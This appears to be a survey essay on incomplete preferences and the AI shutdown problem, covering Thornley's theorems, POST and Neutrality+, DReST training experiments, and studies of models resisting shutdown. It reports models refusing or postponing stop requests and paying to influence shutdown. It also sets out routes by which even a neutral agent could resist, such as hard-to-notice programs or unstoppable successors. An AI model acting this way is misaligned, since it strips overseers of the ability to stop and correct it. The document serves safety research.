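The guarantee covers only gaps between classes of options, where options are ranked within each class and unranked across classes. The pizzas can't be divided this way. Plain cheese ranks below both pepperoni and mushroom, so all three would have to be in the same class, but pepperoni and mushroom are unranked. The pizza with both toppings is better than all the others, so no gap between two pizzas is certain to survive. Most social orderings are like this too, since spending the money on nothing is worse than spending it on either clinics or preschools.

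Separate classes require what Thornley calls global gaps, which no improvement can close. His own gap between pistachio and mint ice cream is only local. Adding chocolate chips to the mint would not close it, but adding raisins would make him prefer the pistachio. Bader's view of population ethics has global gaps because it never ranks populations of different sizes. The preferences that Thornley wants to give AI agents have the same structure, so Petersen's limit fits them better than it fits a city's budget.

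### Permitted plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth isn't satisfied by the argument about known choices. He replies to Petersen that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling has moved to the first moment. Petersen answers that an agent choosing from A, A+ and B may pick B today and A+ if it faces the same choice tomorrow, so picking B doesn't show that it prefers B to A+.

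A two-step choice shows why both descriptions can fit the same agent.

1. The agent has an ordinary pepperoni pizza. It may keep it or swap it for mushroom.
2. If it took the mushroom, it may keep that or swap it for pepperoni with extra cheese.

Petersen's rule forbids keeping the ordinary pepperoni, because pepperoni with extra cheese is available and better. The agent must therefore swap the ordinary pepperoni for the mushroom, although it has no preference between them. It may then either keep the mushroom or swap it for the pepperoni with extra cheese. If it always swaps, it behaves like an agent that ranks pepperoni with extra cheese first, mushroom second and ordinary pepperoni last. If it always keeps the mushroom, it behaves like an agent that ranks mushroom first, and if it tosses a coin, like one that is indifferent between the two. In all three cases, the agent can't lose anything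 to a money pump here, and its choices are consistent with complete preferences.

Evidence of a gap has to come from other choices. Petersen gives an example with two choices in a row, which we can imagine being made on two evenings. On the first, the agent chooses between ordinary pepperoni and mushroom with extra cheese (scores of 1 and 11). On the second, it chooses between pepperoni with extra cheese and ordinary mushroom.

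| First evening | Second evening | Pepperoni lover's total | Mushroom lover's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | Pepperoni with extra cheese | 21 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | Mushroom | 10 | 10 |
| Mushroom with extra cheese | Pepperoni with extra cheese | 12 | 12 |
| Mushroom with extra cheese | Mushroom | 1 | 21 |

The rule forbids the second plan, because the third is better on both scales, and permits the other three. An agent with complete preferences that evaluates each evening separately couldn't permit all three, because it would have to be indifferent between the options on both evenings. Mushroom with extra cheese would then be exactly as good as ordinary pepperoni, and ordinary mushroom would be exactly as good as pepperoni with extra cheese. Since ordinary pepperoni is worse than pepperoni with extra cheese, mushroom with extra cheese would be worse than ordinary mushroom.

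An observer who saw the agent face these two evenings many times and follow each of the three plans could infer that its preferences had a gap. A single run wouldn't reveal the gap, since each plan is best under some complete ordering. Many runs wouldn't reveal it either if the agent always broke ties in the same way. Suppose it always picks the plan with the highest total when the pepperoni lover's scores have a weight of 47%. It never violates Petersen's rule, because a plan with the highest weighted total can't be worse than another on both scales. But it behaves in every situation as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's results show that an agent doesn't have to behave this way to avoid losses, but they don't rule it out.

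Whether this matters depends on why the designer wanted gaps. If the aim was only to avoid claiming that preschools are better than clinics, it is enough that the agent was permitted to choose either. That isn't enough if the gap was supposed to leave the decision to somebody else. Suppose 50 cities vote for clinics and 50 for preschools, and an AI system carries out the results. If the system cares only about the welfare of patients and families, it faces the same numbers as the committee in the restaurant. It can improve both groups' averages by giving preschools to the cities that voted for clinics, and clinics with an extra nurse to the cities that voted for preschools. Petersen's rule forbids the system from carrying out all the votes, because this swap is better on both scales.

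Wentworth is therefore right to be concerned with actual behaviour in cases like this, and a different rule for choosing among unranked plans wouldn't address that concern. The designer would have to make the system's preferences depend on whether each city gets what it voted for, so that overriding a vote makes an outcome worse by those preferences.

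## Can incomplete preferences keep an agent from resisting shutdown?

Designers want people to be able to switch an AI agent off when they choose, but an agent with almost any goal has a reason to interfere, because it can usually achieve more by staying on. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers correct it. Such an agent lets them alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures and builds only corrigible successors. Shutdownability requires only that the agent not resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

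### A knife edge

Soares and colleagues start with a utility function in two parts. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent gets its ordinary utility. If somebody does, it gets a fixed utility, c, for shutting down. They prove that the agent will give something up to prevent the button from being pressed if c is too low, and to cause it to be pressed if c is too high.

Suppose staying on is worth 40 to the agent, and the chance that somebody presses the shutdown button is 0.9. The agent can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.95, but either action would reduce the value of staying on to 39.

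| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 + 0.9c |
| Prevent the pressing | 35.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause the pressing | 1.95 + 0.95c |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff c is between about 38.9 and 41. If the penalty for interfering is 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 39.9 and 40.1. As the penalty approaches zero, only a payoff of exactly 40 works. The required payoff also changes with the agent's prospects. If staying on becomes worth 60, a payoff of 40 is far too low and the agent resists.

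Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique adjusts an agent's payoff for shutting down so that it always equals what the agent expects from staying on. Soares and colleagues show that an agent with the version they study acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. It may also press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it stays on only after heads, so staying on is worth 10 and the payoff for shutting down rises to 10. Its expected utility rises from 5 to 10, even though the odds of heads haven't changed.

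### Three theorems about complete preferences

Thornley's theorems also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. In his model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. The First Theorem is that an agent that prefers staying on will reliably choose to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably choose to cause it. The proof relies mainly on a modest condition, that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X. The other conditions include transitivity, looking one step ahead and not caring about button-pressing for its own sake.

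The Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be neutral about when it is shut down. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and, to be useful, must prefer finding more. It might find 0 to 5 facts before an early shutdown or 0 to 5 before a late one, which gives 36 pairs of one short history and one long one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts with early shutdown and 2 with late shutdown, it must prefer 3 with late shutdown to 3 with early shutdown, because it prefers 3 facts to 2. By the same reasoning, each short history can tie with at most one long history, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

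The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes accept a loss to act on these preferences. Suppose the agent would rather find 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 5 each day, and would rather find 5 each day than 6 today and 1 tomorrow. Now compare finding 5 each day with finding 5 today and then shutting down.

- If the agent prefers to carry on, transitivity implies that it prefers 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today and shutdown. It would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown.
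- If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers 5 today and shutdown to 6 today and 1 tomorrow. It would give up a fact today to be shut down.
- If it is indifferent, both of these follow.

An agent with complete preferences must prefer carrying on, prefer shutting down, or be indifferent between the two. An agent with a preferential gap between them is in none of these positions. Thornley considers other solutions, such as training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He doubts that developers could confirm that the dislike was general and strong enough, so he explores giving up completeness instead.

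### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, last revised in July 2026, Thornley proposes that developers train agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths.

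Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that chooses at random between two options counts as having no preference between them. Developers can therefore aim for POST by rewarding an agent for varying the lengths it chooses, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The fact-finding agent would then have no preference between the options in any of the 36 pairs, but for any given shutdown time it would still prefer to find more facts before then.

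This seems to imply that a POST-agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley replies that a capable agent never faces such a clear choice between lengths. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, so it will always give every length some chance, however small. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then both gambles over the same lengths, and POST alone doesn't determine how the agent compares them.

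### From POST to Neutrality+

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 10 if people shut it down early and 40 if they shut it down late. Resisting lowers its payoff by 1 either way and raises the chance of a late shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 (chance 0.9) | 40 (chance 0.1) | 13 |
| Resist | 9 (chance 0.1) | 39 (chance 0.9) | 36 |

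An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because the expected value of resisting is 36 and that of allowing shutdown is only 13. Thornley wants an agent that instead compares the two options separately for each length of time it might run. It would find that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, by 10 to 9 for the shorter run and 40 to 39 for the longer, and would ignore the fact that resisting makes the longer run more likely.

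His derivation first extends POST to gambles. When two gambles share no lengths, Negative Dominance is enough, because the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other. When the lengths partly overlap, he uses a cycle. The table shows earnings in three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
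| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

Each gamble has a better outcome than the next in two states, and in the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the outcomes there. F compares with A in the same way. An agent that preferred each gamble to the next would therefore have cyclic preferences. Thornley argues that an agent with any preference between gambles with partly overlapping lengths would have cyclic preferences like these, so it must have none. This argument is open to doubt, because an agent could have a few isolated preferences of that kind without following the general pattern. Developers could also train agents directly to lack such preferences.

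The next condition, which Thornley calls Neutrality, is that an agent won't accept a loss to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If a spinning wheel picks your free ice cream and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the server to favour one. In the shutdown example, the agent has no preference between an early shutdown with 10 and a late one with 40. Resisting shifts probability between them and makes both worse, so the agent prefers not to resist.

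This condition goes beyond the usual theory of incomplete preferences. We can represent a POST-agent with a set of utility functions, each of which adds an amount k to the earnings from a late shutdown, with one function for every positive or negative value of k. The functions all rank histories of the same length the same way, but their rankings of histories of different lengths conflict. Allowing shutdown scores 13 + 0.1k, and resisting scores 36 + 0.9k. Resisting scores higher if k is above −28.75 and lower if k is below it, so the two are unranked, and an agent that followed expected multi-utility and maximality could resist. Neutrality rules this out, but neutral agents violate Independence, as Thornley acknowledges.

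He also argues that ordinary training will favour the condition. If a coffee-fetching agent picks at random between two identical cups, its user presumably doesn't care which one it brings. Paying a bribe to get the right-hand cup would therefore waste money, and developers would train the agent not to do it. The argument is weaker for shutdown times. The agent chooses randomly between those because developers trained it to, and its users may care very much how long it keeps working.

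Thornley then adds maximality, with a random choice among the options it permits. The agent therefore never resists shutdown if some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting at every length and better at one or more. He thinks such an option nearly always exists, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

A useful agent also has to make investments that pay off only if it stays on. Suppose it can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Earning $1 now is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late, so Neutrality gives no answer. Thornley therefore needs a common scale for payoffs under early and late shutdown, which developers can set by training the agent to be indifferent between particular even-chance gambles. If a dollar counts equally whether shutdown comes early or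 late, the argument for investing is as follows.

1. Investing yields 0 if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late. By Neutrality, it is better than an even chance of 0 with early shutdown or 2.5 with late shutdown.
2. On the common scale, that gamble is exactly as good as an even chance of 1.2 with early shutdown or 1.3 with late shutdown, since 1.2 has moved from one length to the other.
3. The new gamble is better at both lengths than earning 1 now, which yields 1 whenever shutdown comes.
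4. By transitivity, the agent invests.

With more than two lengths, the proof repeats the exchange in step 2 and uses a weak form of Independence. Under the resulting rule, Neutrality+, the agent adds up its expected utility at each length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. In the shutdown example, allowing shutdown scores 50 and resisting it scores 48. By changing the scales, developers can make the agent act as if shutdown had any fixed probability at each time, but the agent always acts as if it can't change those probabilities.

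Neutrality+ gives an agent complete preferences over gambles that share the same possible lengths of time before shutdown, and a capable agent never faces any other gambles. The gaps in its preferences therefore matter mainly in training, where the agent learns to have no preference about when it is shut down.

### Why gaps in a social ordering are not enough

An incomplete social ordering usually isn't enough to make an agent neutral about shutdown. POST needs global gaps, which remain however much one option improves, but most gaps in a social ordering are local, so a large enough improvement closes them. Suppose k, the bonus for a late shutdown, ranges only from −20 to 20. Resisting scores 23 + 0.8k more than allowing shutdown, which is at least 7, so the agent resists. If the range began at −30, the two options would be unranked, but raising the earnings from a late shutdown to 80 would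 make resisting better again.

The gaps also have to fall between different shutdown times. A social ordering has gaps where values such as health and schooling conflict, but switching off a good liver-allocation system a year early might cause deaths and bring no benefit. The ordering would then rank the later shutdown higher, and an agent that followed it would have a reason to resist. Same-number views in population ethics have global gaps, but these fall between populations of different sizes.

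A designer who wants POST must therefore give the agent a preference gap that the social ordering doesn't contain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, so that nothing else can outweigh them.

### How a neutral agent could still resist

Petersen's limit on trammelling leaves a POST-agent free to choose among trajectory lengths, but it doesn't stop the agent from gaining by trades across chance events. In this setting, Wentworth's worry about such trades is the problem that Soares and colleagues call managing the news.

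Suppose an agent will have earned 2 by the end of its second timestep. If a coin lands heads, it will run for a third timestep and earn nothing more. If the coin lands tails, there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down before the third timestep and a 20% chance that it will continue and earn 3 more. With late shutdown, the agent earns 2.5 on average. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would resist shutdown on its behalf after tails, raising its chance of continuing from 20% to 80%. Its average with late shutdown would then rise to about 3.33, and it would still earn 2 with early shutdown. A neutral agent will build the robot if doing so doesn't reduce its earnings. If it gives early and late shutdown equal weight, it will give up as much as about 0.42 to build the robot.

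Thornley replies that the agent has to bind itself before the coin lands, since afterwards it would have no reason to spend resources on resistance. People can ensure that such commitments take a lot of resources. A neutral agent would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, even one so obvious that people would almost certainly shut the agent down at once. These replies work well for robots, but a capable agent might be able to write a small program using almost no resources, and the program that uses the fewest could also be hard to notice.

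A neutral agent may also resist if it treats surviving as evidence of its power. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 with early shutdown and 3 with late shutdown, while resisting yields 0 and 10. Neutrality doesn't rank these options, but Neutrality+ favours resisting if early and late shutdown count equally. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail. An agent could also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button, so he recommends several independent ways to switch the agent off.

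Successor agents are a harder problem, because POST covers only the agent's own shutdown. If the agent values what a helper produces after the agent has gone, a helper that nobody can switch off may be worth more however long the agent runs. A neutral agent would then choose to build it. Thornley answers that the easiest way for an agent to make helpers is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which people could watch for. But an agent could hire a different model, or leave a simple program running, without training anything.

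### Thorstad's doubts about the problem

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown is incomplete. He considers agents that people have asked to stop and whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The usual informal argument is that staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them.

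He objects to Thornley's First Theorem with an example about his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will prefer to comply. Such an agent would care whether it interfered with the button after a request, but one of the theorem's conditions is that it doesn't care. The objection is fair, but it assumes that developers have managed to make the agent care about harm or people's wishes. Thornley designed POST for cases where they have failed, and his standard example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

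Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might easily steal an albino one. Thorstad rejects this assumption because current systems learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft.

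The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then told them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept answering problems 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Separately, DeepMind researchers eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down.

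Thorstad notes that this was a single task and that continuing it did no serious harm. The results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. They provide less evidence about an agent with a strong aim of its own, since these models were only finishing work the researchers had given them.

### The cost in performance

Even if catastrophic resistance is unlikely, POST could be a worthwhile precaution if its drawbacks are small. Thorstad thinks they are large. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he should evade his taxes because he will be richer if he hasn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

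Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay because you would rather lose $10 than have your windscreen smashed. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a later shutdown, so it makes no mistake by its own standards by not paying. But its users may well have that preference, and they bear the loss. Thornley gives an example in which an agent can earn a user $1 honestly or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it remains on afterwards.

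| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | User's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 99% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 1% | $3 |

A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more however long the agent runs before shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent will then let people switch it off and retrain it to avoid theft. This is a good answer when people notice the harm and can repair it, but it is less comforting if the agent's first reckless choice does lasting damage.

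Neutral agents can still be careful about other dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car hasn't been shut down in this sense. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot knows the signal will come at the fifth timestep. Crossing a busy road now gives it an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, while waiting for a gap guarantees 3. The robot waits because crossing now would earn only 2 on average.

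Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. An ordinary agent presses the button if that lets it collect more coins. A POST-agent picks between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long one offers. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one offered 1, it would average 50.5 coins. The loss could be larger under Neutrality+, because an agent that could only change the chances of a long game would never press the button if pressing it cost a coin at either length.

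This loss of performance is hard to separate from the safety benefit, because an agent that gives something up to keep running when that helps its user has the same motive to resist when its user wants it to stop. Developers can recover some of the loss by making the agent value honest work and careful conduct directly, not only as ways to avoid being switched off.

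## Can agents be trained to have incomplete preferences?

An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between shutdown times, but still does its best whichever time it gets. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward, doesn't produce this behaviour. Suppose a short run can earn 2 and a long run can earn 3. If the agent picks the short run with probability p, it earns 3 − p on average, which is highest when p is 0. If both runs earned the same reward, every value of p would too, so training wouldn't push the agent towards an even split.

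Value-based training methods such as Q-learning can't teach an agent to randomise, because they estimate what each action is worth and take the best one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, together with a new reward function.

### A reward for variety

The function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

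λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run earn the same reward before the discount.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and runs can be either short or long. The first run has a multiplier of 1. If it was short, the second run's multiplier is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it is also short, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it is long.

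An agent that remembered its first choice would alternate between options. To prevent this, the designers hide its past choices and make every run in the series look the same, so the agent has to choose with the same probabilities each time.

| Policy over two runs | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always short | 1.949 |
| Short 90% of the time | 1.968 |
| Short 50% of the time | 2.001 |
| Alternate, which requires memory | 2.054 |

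Without memory, the even split is best.

### Is an even split always optimal?

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of two or more runs, every policy that maximises expected reward collects as much as possible at each length it chooses, and chooses every length equally often. Such a policy collects as much as possible because the multiplier is always positive, so collecting more always earns more reward.

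To argue for the second half, they start with a policy that favours one length over the other. They equalise the probabilities of the two lengths in the last run, then in the last two, and so on back to the first. Equalising the last run raises the expected reward, because the agent has probably chosen the favoured length more often already and would earn less for choosing it again. But equalising an earlier run can lower the reward from later ones, because an agent that rarely chooses long runs builds up a large bonus for them and collects it when it finally chooses one.

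In long series this second effect can win. With two lengths, an agent that picks the short run with probability p and performs perfectly earns, on average, in run i

λ^(−(i − 1)/2) × [p(1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p))^(i − 1)].

Thornley and colleagues used 64 runs and a λ of 0.9. The 64 runs add up to 66.9 for an even split and 67.6 for a split of 68 to 32, so the theorem is false as stated. With 32 runs, the even split is best again.

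The error matters little for the proposal, because the uneven policy earns only about 1% more and is still random. The agents in the experiment came close to an even split anyway, perhaps because a learning step that credits each choice only with the reward from its own run always favours the rarer length. Designers who want the guarantee can use shorter series or a λ closer to 1.

### Collecting coins

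Thornley and colleagues measure the two halves of POST separately.

- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose. In symbols, it is Σ P(l) × C(l)/m(l), where P(l) is the probability of length l and C(l) is the expected value of the coins collected at that length.
- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l). With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice.

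In their main experiment, an agent moves around a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins collected, for 131,072 runs each.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
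|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The DReST agents' neutrality is consistent with a split of about 46 to 54. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents, since they learned about both coins and lengths from each run, so they needed little extra training. But the usefulness score doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing short runs. An agent that split its runs evenly and always took the best coin for each length would score a perfect 1 while collecting an average of 2.5 per run, when it could have collected 3.

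Outside a gridworld, developers may not know the divisor m, so Thornley and colleagues tested training without it while varying the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length yielded ten times as much as the other, so the agents still chose the rarer length at least about 11% of the time.

Random choice alone doesn't show that an agent has a preferential gap, because an indifferent agent may also choose at random. Thornley and colleagues address this with a version of the small-improvement test. Their agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between each of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. A single agent that made all these choices couldn't be indifferent between the short run and both long runs. But the choices came from different grids, and the researchers trained separate agents for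 each grid, so each agent could have been indifferent between the two lengths in the grid it was trained on.

### One agent in many settings

Cullen and colleagues trained each agent to handle many environments. They used neural networks and two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained the agents on 976 grids. They then tested the agents on 200 variants of grid designs that hadn't appeared in training.

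| Agent | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents were less useful than the other agents on the training grids but more useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising stopped the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. These agents were less neutral than those in the single-grid experiment, with neutrality corresponding to a split of about 21 to 79.

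The same team fine-tuned four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In one training prompt, the model's task is to analyse a dataset for an economist. It can choose shutdown after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or choose shutdown after 100,000 and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9. The team generated 32 answers to each prompt in parallel, so no answer could depend on the others.

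On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the DReST models had usefulness of at least 0.99 and neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88. Models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward had neutrality of at most 0.06. The DReST models' true neutrality is probably higher, because the estimates used only eight answers per prompt, and with so few answers even a model that chose perfectly evenly would average only about 0.90. Most of the randomness in the models' choices remained when the order of the options was fixed, so they weren't just reacting to the order.

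This is better evidence of a gap than the coin experiments, because one model faced many different pairs of scores. A model that was indifferent between early and late shutdown only at a fixed exchange rate would choose predictably for most of those pairs.

### Paying to stay on

A model that chooses at random when neither option requires giving anything up might still give something up to avoid an early shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested for this with prompts unlike those in training. In one prompt, the model is summarising a legal case and could write a script that would change its chances of an early shutdown.

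| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | Scores 3 (chance 65%) | Scores 9 (chance 35%) | 5.1 |
| Write the script | Scores 1 (chance 25%) | Scores 7 (chance 75%) | 5.5 |

Writing the script lowers the score by 2 no matter when shutdown happens, so a neutral agent declines, while a model that maximises its expected score writes it. The table below shows how often the models gave up points to influence shutdown, on 500 prompts of this kind and on 300 more where doing so raised the expected score by only about 0.4.

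| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

These figures come from a correction that Cullen and colleagues published in October 2026, after they found that the order of the options had caused some of their earlier results. They had originally reported that DReST roughly halved the probability of influencing shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. The corrected effect is in the same direction but much smaller.

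Several results suggest that DReST didn't make the models more random in general. The DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved the score at one or both shutdown times and lowered it at neither. They did so at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the score at each time and the expected score. Two models also fell below 50% on the small-gain test, and added randomness alone wouldn't push a model from above 50% to below it.

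So the training carries over only partly to a new kind of choice. On the main test, every DReST model still paid in at least about two-thirds of cases, whereas a neutral agent would never pay.

### Do current models resist shutdown?

The models that companies deploy haven't had this training, and how often they resist shutdown depends heavily on how people ask them to stop. In the maths-problem study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the instruction to comply applied even in the middle of a task. Thorstad reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researchers who eliminated resistance by explaining how to shut down, also eliminated it by telling the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. An agent that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing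 that.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of situations. They take a record of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check that the request carries its operator's signature. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench (fixing bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

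The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a stop request inside a file or query result that the model was reading. Stopping counted as an error in the tests with hidden requests. These are the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
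| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check. This fits the DeepMind result, since much of the apparent resistance may be doubt about what the request means or who sent it. A model that stops for anyone would score well on a simple shutdown test, but an attacker could stop it by adding a line to a spreadsheet.

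Doubt doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the system had confirmed the signature. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because its budget was running out, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In each of the three settings, 26% to 34% of non-compliant responses said that the task came first or that the work was nearly finished. A lack of preference about shutdown times seems most likely to help in these cases. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

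DReST wouldn't make a model better at recognising its operator. Cullen and colleagues also test whether a model will give something up to change its chances of shutdown, while Biyani and colleagues test whether it obeys a direct request. Running ShutdownMod on DReST models would show whether the training affects both behaviours.

### From random choice to a stable lack of preference

An agent that randomises between options in training by definition lacks a preference between them there. Thornley and colleagues predict that it will also refuse to give anything up to delay its shutdown, because doing so would be wasteful.

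Suppose an agent can freely choose the length of half its runs, and it makes half of those long. Each of its other runs has a 30% chance of being long, and the agent gives something up to raise that chance to 70%. Overall, 60% of its runs are long. It could reach 60% without giving anything up by choosing the long run 90% of the time when it can choose, and leaving the 30% chance alone. Thornley and colleagues prove a general version of this result and infer that training will discourage such sacrifices, because it discourages waste.

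The argument is sound, but the saving depends on how often the agent has a free choice. If only 1% of its runs offered one, always choosing the long run would raise its share of long runs by half a percentage point, which would replace only about 1 payment in 80. Deployed agents will rarely be able to choose their own shutdown time for free, so avoiding waste gives them little reason to stop paying. Training would have to include many choices of both kinds to create much pressure to stop.

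An agent could also randomise because it has learned that randomising earns reward. It would behave exactly like a neutral agent in training, but might try to avoid being shut down once it believed nobody was scoring it. Cullen and colleagues hope that neutrality will generalise more reliably than other training targets, since it is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. They plan to test this by comparing neutrality with those other targets.

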